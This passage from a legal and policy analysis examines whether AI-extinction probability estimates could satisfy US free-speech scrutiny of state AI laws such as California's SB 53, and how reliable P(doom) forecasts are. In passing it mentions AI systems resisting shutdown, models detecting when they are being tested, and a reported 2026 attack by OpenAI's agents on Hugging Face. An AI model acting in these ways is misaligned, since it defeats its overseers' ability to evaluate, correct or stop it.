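Nobody recorded a decision to keep probabilities out of these laws, so the reasons must partly be inferred. A sponsor can put any quotation into a draft, but an enacted finding has to be acceptable to a majority and usually to a governor. SB 53 also had to satisfy a governor who had just asked for empirical evidence. A law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans needs less justification than one that halts construction or sends people to prison, so its supporters have little reason to defend a disputed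 number.

A law is also easier to administer if it addresses a defined harm. A developer can begin to test whether its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it could not test whether the model raises the probability of extinction from 10% to 11%.

This pattern is based on only a few documents. The four California analyses share much of their text, New York borrowed California's definition, and all the 2026 federal bills and speeches discussed here come from one senator and his allies.

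## The constitutional test: harms that are "real, not merely conjectural"

A developer that challenges a frontier AI law on free-speech grounds will probably argue that the feared catastrophe is speculative. The rule for judging that argument comes from a cable television case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994). Congress worried that cable companies would drop local broadcast stations, which competed with them for advertising, and that the stations would then fail. Broadcast stations were the only source of television for nearly 40% of American households. The Cable Act of 1992 therefore required larger cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations, and the cable industry sued.

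The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and readily agreed that preserving free local television was important. But Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a government that restricts speech to prevent a harm must also show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The government must do more than "posit the existence of the disease sought to be cured".

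Kennedy also wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, because lawmakers often have to rely on inferences "for which complete empirical support may be unavailable". A judge should check that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", not reweigh the evidence from scratch. Substantial evidence is enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if others would conclude differently.

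The government's evidence fell short even of that. Congress had held three years of hearings and included a finding in the Act that local broadcasting would be "seriously jeopardized" without the rule. A 1988 survey found that about 20% of cable systems had dropped or refused a local station at least once, but the record did not show when this happened or how many of the stations were later restored. No one produced evidence of a station that went bankrupt, gave up its license or lost serious revenue as a result. The Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence, then upheld the rule in 1997 on a record enlarged with expert submissions, sworn declarations and industry documents.

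Only four of the nine justices, including Kennedy himself, endorsed the part of his opinion that contains the phrase "real, not merely conjectural." Justice John Paul Stevens, whose vote was needed to send the case back, wrote separately that he was in "substantial agreement" with Kennedy's analysis. The Court has since relied on both halves of the passage, so pointing out that only four justices endorsed it would do little to help a company avoid the deference or a state avoid the burden of proof.

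### Four things to prove

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to establish four points:

1. The law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech.
2. The harm to that interest is real.
3. The law will reduce the harm directly and materially.
4. The law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Strong evidence on one point does not make up for a gap in another, so the importance of human survival is not evidence that AI threatens it. Even if a law's supporters are right about the danger, the law can fail on the third point if it would not reduce that danger. On the fourth point, the *Turner* record lacked findings on how many channels cable operators would drop and whether they had spare capacity, so the Court could not tell how much speech the rule displaced.

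Most of the argument over an extinction claim would concern the second point, and lawyers can read "real" in two ways. On a strict reading, the harm must already have occurred somewhere, which no state could show for extinction. On a looser reading, a well-founded prediction is enough.

### The case for requiring a past example

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) best supports the strict reading. Florida barred accountants from visiting or telephoning potential clients without an invitation. The state's accountancy board feared that accountants who sought clients in this way would cheat them or go easy on them in audits. Scott Fane, who had built his practice in New Jersey by calling businesses, sued and won 8–1.

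Kennedy, who wrote this opinion too, said that "mere speculation or conjecture" could not justify the ban. The board had no studies showing that soliciting business clients led to fraud or compromised audits, and no anecdotes from Florida or any other state. It had a sworn statement from a former chairman, Louis Dooner, who reasoned that an accountant who solicits clients "is obviously in need of business and may be willing to bend the rules". Kennedy dismissed this as "a series of conclusory statements". A report by the accountants' professional body had found no data to support such fears.

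A P(doom) published without reasons has the same weakness as Dooner's statement. He knew the profession well, but he gave the Court his conclusion and very little it could check.

Florida also argued that it could ban solicitation as a precaution, because private meetings are hard to monitor. Kennedy answered that a state acting in advance must still be addressing "what is in fact a serious problem". He warned that without this requirement, a state could easily restrict speech for purposes that would not justify the restriction. That risk is the strongest reason for demanding past examples, since a legislature that dislikes a company can always predict that the company will do harm.

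However, *Edenfield* supports less than the strict reading requires. Kennedy listed kinds of evidence that Florida lacked, and one of them, a study, can support a prediction as well as document an injury. The lack of examples was also unusually strong evidence against the claimed harm in that case, because twenty-one states placed no specific restrictions on solicitation by accountants. If solicitation led to fraud, someone should have been able to find cases there. The lack of a past extinction is much weaker evidence against the risk, because people can observe only a world in which extinction has not happened. A judge could more fairly ask for examples if a state claimed that AI models already in wide use often cause smaller disasters.

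### The case for accepting a prediction

Kennedy's wording in *Turner* favors the looser reading. He applied the test to laws meant to "prevent anticipated harms" as well as to laws that remedy past harms, and he asked the government for more of the "predictive or historical evidence" on which Congress had relied. The word "or" suggests that either kind of evidence could be enough.

Stevens went further and would have upheld the cable rule immediately. He wrote that "[a]n industry need not be in its death throes" before Congress may protect it. He thought Congress could have predicted that cable companies would drop stations, even if none had yet dropped any, because the companies had the power and a financial incentive to do so.

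Some arguments for AI risk have this form, including the argument that an advanced system would have an incentive to resist being switched off. But the cable companies' power and incentives followed from undisputed facts about their market, while LeCun and others dispute whether an AI system would have comparable incentives and act on them. A judge could therefore accept Stevens's reasoning about cable and reject the same reasoning about AI.

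The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) nearly rules out the strict reading, at least in national security cases. Congress had prohibited companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its operations there were freed from Chinese control. The government feared that China would use TikTok to gather data on the app's 170 million American users. TikTok argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data because it had better ways to spy.

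No justice dissented. The Court accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok in this way but upheld the law because TikTok had given no basis for concluding that the government's prediction was unreasonable. It did not estimate how likely the harm was or say how likely it had to be. A state defending an AI law would quote this passage, since it defeats the argument that a harm is conjectural merely because it hasn't happened.

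But besides the prediction, the TikTok record documented what data the app collected, Chinese laws that require companies to help with intelligence work, and China's long effort to build databases on Americans. The only step without direct proof was China's use of this particular company. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, conceded that forecasting a foreign adversary's behavior takes "large elements of prophecy", but the record the government had built "after years of study" persuaded him.

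### When the government invokes security

The Court had deferred to security predictions before. In 2010 it considered a federal ban on giving foreign terrorist organizations material support, including legal services and advice. The challengers wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers with humanitarian and political work. The Court held, six to three, that the government could prohibit even this nonviolent support, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

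The government did not have to show that a particular lesson in peaceful negotiation led to a particular attack. Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* explains that Congress and the executive branch agreed that any contribution could help the groups' criminal aims, and that courts should give weight to that shared view because those branches know more about security and foreign relations. According to EBSCO's summary, Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent called for specific evidence that the advice would harm national security, "rather than general assertion".

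Breyer's standard would be hard for an extinction claim to meet, and the majority's is also stricter than it first appears. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2010) points out that both organizations had committed numerous terrorist attacks, some of which had harmed Americans. The Court therefore had to accept a prediction about how outside help would affect existing violence, not a prediction that peaceful groups would become violent.

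In the TikTok case, the Court drew on the 2010 decision in giving "substantial respect" to the government's "informed judgment", because information about evolving threats can be hard to obtain. Wang and Lee (2026) argue that such deference lowers the evidentiary threshold once the government raises security concerns, so that predictions can sustain a law "even in the absence of concrete proof". Courts could defer in the same way on a federal AI law aimed at biological weapons or foreign hackers. They are less certain to do so on a law aimed at AI systems that escape control on their own, since intelligence agencies have no special record of predicting what software will do.

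### Novel claims need more evidence

The U.S. Supreme Court's campaign finance decision in *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000) best explains why some governments have to prove more than others. Missouri capped donations to candidates, at $1,075 for statewide offices, and a political committee argued that the state had not shown that larger donations caused corruption. Justice David Souter wrote that the amount of evidence required "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised". The Court repeated the rule in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003).

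Missouri won with modest evidence because corruption through large donations was neither new nor implausible. The state keeps no legislative history, but it offered a sworn statement from a state senator that large contributions have "the real potential to buy votes". The courts also considered newspaper reports and several scandals. The senator's opinion was no better supported than a single researcher's P(doom), but it concerned a kind of misconduct that judges already knew about.

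Souter still required evidence, writing that the Court had "never accepted mere conjecture" as enough. Limits on donations have their own standard of review, and he rejected the claim that *Turner*'s "real, not merely conjectural" requirement had been added to it. A state could therefore cite his sliding scale in defense of an AI law, but could not assume that a record as thin as Missouri's would be enough.

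The same scale helps explain a more recent win for a state. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (June 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. Justice Clarence Thomas called intermediate scrutiny "deferential but not toothless" and said little about empirical proof that pornography harms children. He relied on earlier decisions that recognized the state's interest in protecting children, and on the long use of age checks in shops. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply because the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

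Extinction through AI is an extremely novel justification, so it should require much more evidence than Missouri or Texas needed. The 2023 statement would help most with plausibility, because its signers make the claim harder to dismiss, but it doesn't make the claim less novel.

California would find SB 53 easier to defend by citing a narrower harm. The law covers AI-enabled cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, and courts are already familiar with expensive cyberattacks by people. California would need to explain what AI adds to a known danger, which is easier than predicting an event with no precedent.

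The table compares the harm each government feared with what it could document.

| Case | Feared harm | What the record showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Edenfield* (1993) | Accountants who solicit clients cheat them or compromise audits | No studies or examples | Ban struck down for business clients |
| *Turner* (1994) | Local television stations fail | Some cable systems had dropped stations; no proof of financial damage | Sent back for more evidence |
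| *Shrink Missouri* (2000) | Large donations corrupt officials | Scandals, press reports and a senator's statement | Upheld |
| *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | Advice and training help terrorist groups | Past attacks; agreement between Congress and the executive | Upheld |
| *TikTok* (2025) | China collects Americans' data through the app | The app's data collection, Chinese law and earlier Chinese data gathering | Upheld |
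| *Paxton* (2025) | Children see pornography online | Easy access by teenagers; a long history of age limits | Upheld |

The looser reading of "real" fits these decisions better. But in all four cases where the government won, it predicted that something already observed would continue or extend further. A state that predicts extinction should expect a judge to ask what has been observed so far and how many further steps separate that from extinction.

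### What changes for a state legislature

Kennedy based part of his deference in *Turner* on Congress's ability to gather and evaluate large amounts of data. State legislatures can hold hearings too, and Missouri and Texas both won under heightened scrutiny, so California and New York can expect some deference. They have a much weaker claim to the additional deference courts give in security cases, because they have no foreign policy or intelligence service comparable to the federal government's.

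It may also matter who made the prediction. Stevens thought Congress's own findings on economic measures deserve more deference than those of administrative agencies. If judges applied the same distinction to states, a prediction by California's legislature would carry more weight than one by an office it created to regulate AI.

A state does not have to do all its own research. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Erie v. Pap's A. M.* (2000), a case about nude dancing, Justice Souter wrote that intermediate scrutiny requires "some demonstration of an evidentiary basis" for the claimed harm. He also quoted an earlier ruling that a city may use evidence from other cities if it reasonably believes the evidence is relevant. New York could therefore rely on experiments described in California's analyses of SB 53, but it would gain little by copying California's quotation of the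 2023 statement.

### Evidence and findings added later

Kennedy wrote in *Turner* that Congress does not have to compile the kind of record that a court or an agency would, and he invited the government to introduce "some additional evidence" when the case returned to the lower court. Missouri likewise used a senator's sworn statement in place of a legislative history. California could therefore try to defend SB 53, a 2025 law, with evidence of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A developer would object that the question is what legislators could reasonably infer when they voted. The enlarged record in *Turner* weakens that objection, but evidence the legislators actually considered would still be safer.

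Legislative findings added after a lawsuit begins would help less than new evidence. The Cable Act already contained a finding that broadcasting was in danger, and the Court still asked for evidence to support it. A legislature that amended its law to declare AI an extinction risk would only restate the claim it had to prove.

A state also has more freedom to improve its evidence than to change its purpose. Kennedy wrote in *Edenfield* that courts applying the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech may not replace the interests a state puts forward with others. Judge Bernal applied that test to California's AB 2013. The findings in SB 53 concern hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. California's lawyers could bring new evidence about any of these, but they would have trouble defending the law as protection against unemployment.

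### If strict scrutiny applies

Developers have good reason to argue that a risk-disclosure law regulates content, since it makes them speak about a particular subject. If a judge agrees and applies strict scrutiny, the state loses much of the deference it would get under *Turner*. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* (2011), the Court refused to extend that deference to a content-based ban and made California bear the risk of uncertainty.

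A law can survive strict scrutiny. In the *TikTok* case, the federal appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law. Gorsuch, who doubted that the law was content-neutral, also found the government's interest compelling. Both had a detailed security record to consider. A state with only disputed predictions would be in a much worse position, because under strict scrutiny uncertainty about the danger counts against the government.

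### A record of signatures and credences

Suppose a state enacts a disclosure law like SB 53 and a judge applies intermediate scrutiny. Suppose also that the legislative record contains only the 2023 extinction-risk statement and the probabilities of AI catastrophe given by Hinton (10% to 20%), Bengio (20%) and Hubinger (over 10%). The state would easily show that preventing mass death is an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

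The record contains little evidence that the harm is real, and it clearly fails the strict reading. Under the looser reading, the judge needs facts or reasoning from which a legislator could infer the danger, and this record contains mainly conclusions. The TikTok record was nearly the opposite, since it documented most of the steps and left the last one to prediction. The signatures and the speakers' professional standing make this record stronger than Dooner's lone statement, and the judge may accept that the concern is serious and sincere. But under *Turner*, the evidence must support the prediction, however many people share it.

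Explanations could help the state even without a past disaster. Kennedy quoted an appeals court as saying that the government needs "either empirical support or at least sound reasoning". Bengio's four-step account of how a catastrophe could happen would therefore help the state more than his 20% figure. The experiments from the SB 53 analyses would add empirical support for some of those steps.

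The record contains no evidence on whether the law would work. The statement recommends no specific measure, and none of the three estimates shows how far the risk would fall if developers had to publish their safety plans. The state would need other evidence, such as testimony from AI company employees about dangers their employers had kept from regulators, or examples of outsiders finding flaws in a published plan.

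The burden on speech depends mostly on what the law requires or forbids. A duty to publish a safety plan burdens a company's speech much less than a ban on developing a model would, if courts treat development as speech at all. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive remedy. Stevens observed in *Turner* that requiring cable companies to carry stations they would have carried anyway hardly limits their freedom. By the same reasoning, a developer that already publishes its safety plans voluntarily would struggle to show that a duty to publish them is a heavy burden.

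## Whether a personal probability is a reliable forecast

A judge may accept that AI researchers sincerely believe there is a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe and still doubt that such figures predict anything. Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for that doubt in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on such estimates, not to people making them. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number without an explanation doesn't provide one. Hinton partly agrees, calling such figures wild guesses.

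### What could justify a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic only by counting similar past cases, using a reliable model, or pointing to a good record on similar questions. They argue that estimates of extinction from AI have none of this support.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Their choice of comparison group might change the result by 20%, which is tolerable for an insurer. Political forecasts are harder because it is less clear which past events to compare. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency changes. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people.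 None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people could control it.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Attempts to model AI rest on much weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that human-level AI needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if correct, that assumption would help predict when AI might match people, but not whether people would lose control of it.

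Narayanan and Kapoor think any record a forecaster could have says little about their skill at predicting AI extinction. Similarly, if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens.

### The trouble with very small probabilities

Records are especially unhelpful when forecasters disagree about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who somehow know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point each time. With ε for the 1% floor, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is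 roughly

1/ε⁴ = 100 million

under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. No one makes that many forecasts, so a person who habitually turns one in a million into 1% could do so for a lifetime without anyone noticing.

This argument is strong against someone who claims to know that the risk is 1% and not 0.0001%, but weaker against estimates as high as Hubinger's 10%. If a person correctly gave each of 50 unrelated disasters a 10% chance, the chance that none would happen is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If none happened, that would be strong evidence that the person's estimates were too high. Hinton, Bengio and Hubinger have no such set of dated predictions to support their figures, but a legislature could start one by asking its witnesses for the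 probabilities of smaller AI incidents over the next year or two.

### Who gives high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction are unlikely to be typical, though differences in wording and two years of AI progress may also explain part of the gap.

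Selection can also produce low estimates. Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimating the risk less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that those who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable burden of proof, but it doesn't show which estimates are more accurate.

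### A legislature has to decide anyway

A lawmaker who refuses to estimate a probability must still vote on the bill. Suppose that a disclosure law costs $1 billion and would remove a thousandth of the risk of human extinction. Count only the 340 million people in the United States and value each life at $10 million, in the range that federal agencies use. The law is worth its cost if the probability of extinction exceeds

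$1 billion / (0.001 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.03%

A legislator who rejects the law as too expensive is acting as though the risk is below 0.03% or the law would do less good than supposed. Hinton's estimate is far above this threshold and LeCun's is below it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which calls experts' figures "guesstimates," similarly asks how high a probability of doom a planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth.

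The threshold doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable, and it depends on another guess, the share of the risk that the law would remove. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such calculations can justify almost anything, because if the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, even a minuscule probability outweighs every other concern. They prefer policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high. The reader also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast with no past cases to support it.

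In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good argument for asking experts for numbers about the next few years. A probability of extinction mainly makes disagreement easier to see, since people who all call the risk "serious" may disagree widely about how likely it is. Even a number doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

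### Structured expert elicitation

Governments already use expert judgment about events they have never seen. In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy needed to estimate the chance that magma would cut through its planned nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Geologists had dated nearby volcanoes, the youngest about 80,000 years old, but there were too few to establish the probability from counts alone. Ten experts examined the data, debated one another's models and gave their own probabilities. Their combined estimate was about 1.5 in 100 million a year, with a 90% range spanning a factor of roughly 90. Federal rules required the department to consider any event with a yearly chance of at least one in 100 million, so it had to study the effects of an eruption despite the wide range.

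This was a structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used expert panels in a 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants. Scientists monitoring the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat have used a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. It works roughly as follows:

- The organizers define each quantity so precisely that an observer could, at least in principle, measure it.
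- The experts answer test questions from their own field, to which only the organizers know the answers. For each one they give a best estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
- They do the same for the questions that actually matter and record their reasons.
- The organizers give more weight to experts whose ranges on the test questions were both accurate and narrow.

The test questions can show that a distinguished expert is too confident. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the true answer about twice. Such an expert has only about a one in 2,400 chance of missing eight or more, so an expert who missed that many would get almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

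Hinton's interview answers fall well short of this kind of elicitation. The deadlines in his forecasts vary, he answered no test questions, and the interviewers chose him because he is famous. An elicitation would also record his own view separately from his adjustment for other people's opinions. A committee could fix many of these problems by questioning him, but test questions would be much harder to find. Volcanologists can be tested on other eruptions, but nobody knows which answerable questions about AI show who is good at predicting extinction.

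### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament to get careful forecasts of extinction. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, participants first made their own forecasts. Experts then debated with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts to debate again and revise their forecasts.

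The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Since they couldn't yet check forecasts for 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This second reward encourages careful work only if better-informed people tend to agree; otherwise it can reward guessing what the crowd thinks.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute's summary, gives median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts in their own fields and 1% among superforecasters.

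Months of argument changed few minds in the tournament run by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), they found this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of an embarrassing correction. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

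Another explanation is that the debate wasn't very good. One participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted calls to explore the disagreements. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained were probably an unusual group. Concern about AI extinction is common among effective altruists, and 42% of the experts had attended one of their meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

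The form of a question can affect the answer more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organizers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute thought this effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested either group. A committee that asks witnesses for a percentage should therefore also ask for odds.

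Narayanan and Kapoor treat the wide spread of forecasts as a sign that the numbers have no basis. The spread still helps a judge see how any one estimate compares with the rest. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is lower than the estimates of at least three-quarters of the tournament's AI experts, and Hendrycks's 80% is far above the middle of either group, so neither could fairly represent what experts think. Wide disagreement also makes further research more valuable, since a result that showed whether the risk was closer to 0.25% or 12% would matter a great deal to policy.

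### What happened next

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
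| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results weaken one reason for a very low estimate, the belief that AI capable enough to be dangerous is a long way off. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction more than quadrupled when the organizers asked them to assume that extremely capable AI would arrive by 2070. The results are weak evidence about whether such an AI would kill everyone, because a person could have predicted every test score correctly and still be wrong about that.

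Across all the scored questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The experts expected 0.60 million tons and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

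Most importantly for a court, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. A company therefore can't use the superforecasters' general record to dismiss a high P(doom), and a state can't use the experts' better predictions of AI test scores to prove one.

A follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Cross-examining two experts about computer science in court might therefore not reveal why they disagree.

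### The 2025 and 2026 panels

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the surveys track what each group believes about AI and why. The experts include economists as well as computer scientists, so their answers aren't directly comparable with those of the tournament's AI experts.

The superforecasters have moved toward the experts on AI's likely importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the superforecasters' average prediction for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Some forecasts were still cautious in April and May. The median expert expected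 the best AI model of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, closed on 10 June 2026, about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median expert's probabilities are 1%, 5% and 10%. Much of the disagreement about danger could therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. A state that quoted only the 10% figure would have to explain why it expected the rapid scenario.

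One forecast in the same survey fits an AI law much better. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The survey's death threshold is close to the one in California's SB 53, but SB 53 has a much lower damage threshold and covers only certain routes to harm, while many forecasters had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

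People will be able to check this forecast fairly soon. The median expert thinks that if the event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives a rough probability of 15% by 2031. The forecast is still a collection of personal judgments, but the experts and the superforecasters roughly agree on it, and it describes the kind of harm that legislators have written into law.

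### How far a warning should move a judge

Someone who can't check an expert's reasoning can still learn something from the expert's worry. How much they learn depends on how likely the expert would be to give the same warning if there were no danger. If an expert often gives warnings when there is no danger, another warning from them is weak evidence, however strongly worded.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact. Let D be the claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe unless people prevent it. Suppose that a judge starts by giving D a probability of 5%. The judge thinks that a particular expert would be 80% likely to warn of catastrophe if D is true and 50% likely to do so if D is false. After hearing the warning, the judge's probability should be

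(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.515 ≈ 7.8%

The warning counts as evidence because the expert is more likely to give it if the danger is real (0.8) than if it is not (0.5). If both figures were 0.8, the judge should stay at 5%. The expert's own P(doom) does not appear in the formula, so hearing someone say "20%" is no reason to adopt 20%. That statement is evidence only if people are more likely to say "20%" when the danger is real.

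The chance of a false alarm strongly affects how much a warning should change a judge's estimate. If the expert belongs to a community that rewards high estimates, or runs a company that benefits from making its product seem powerful, a judge might raise that chance from 50% to 75%. The warning would then raise the judge's probability only from 5% to 5.3%. If the expert had just a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the warning would raise it to about 30%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. An expert who is 80% likely to warn if D is true has a 20% chance of staying calm in that case. If the same expert has a 50% chance of staying calm when D is false, their lack of concern should lower the judge's probability from 5% to about 2%.

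A second expert's warning adds as much as the first's only if they reached their views separately. If each expert would give a warning 80% of the time when D is true and 50% of the time when D is false, two independent warnings would raise the judge's probability to 11.9%. But suppose the second expert mostly trusts the first, and would repeat the first's warning 95% of the time if D is true and 93% of the time if D is false. The second warning should then raise the judge's probability only from 7.8% to 7.9%. The overlapping signatures on the 2023 statement have the same weakness.

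All these inputs are judgments, and a judge who chose different ones would get a different answer. The formula is more useful for guiding the questioning of witnesses than for calculating a verdict. A lawyer can ask whether the witness has predicted disasters that didn't happen, what would make the witness less worried, and whether the estimate came from the witness's own work or from a colleague. An employee's account of a failed safety test may change a judge's estimate more than a famous scientist's probability does, because such a specific account would be much less likely if the tests had gone well.

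### Evidence for harms nobody has observed

California's advisers faced a similar problem when Governor Newsom asked for guidance after vetoing SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that evidence need not be limited to harms that have already occurred. Because the science of AI is immature, the report defines evidence broadly, as systematic analysis that considers new scientific findings and the wider context. This includes models, simulations, historical comparisons, and adversarial tests, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail.

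They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The example shows that prediction can be evidence, but it favors their argument because physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the example and still reject every published P(doom) estimate.

The California report doesn't rely on any P(doom). It says that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, and it groups risks by the evidence for them. The evidence is clear for scams and fake intimate images. It is unclear but growing for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and expert predictions of when such risks might cause large-scale harm range from a few months to decades. The report cites test results, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed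 94% of expert virologists. It also warns that the tests may underestimate the danger, because models can often detect when someone is testing them.

Under their definition, a bare "10%" from an interview would hardly count as evidence, while Bengio's four steps, with a reason for each value, would come much closer. Bengio and Narayanan were among the reviewers of the draft, but that doesn't mean either endorsed the result. The definition doesn't bind courts, but it is close to what Justice Kennedy asked for in *Turner* because it accepts predictions but requires support for them.

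Researchers were also debating how much evidence governments should have before they act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring too much evidence leads lawmakers to neglect risks that are hard to study. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The California report cites the same two industries, which hid or misrepresented their own findings, but says it isn't accusing AI companies of doing the same.

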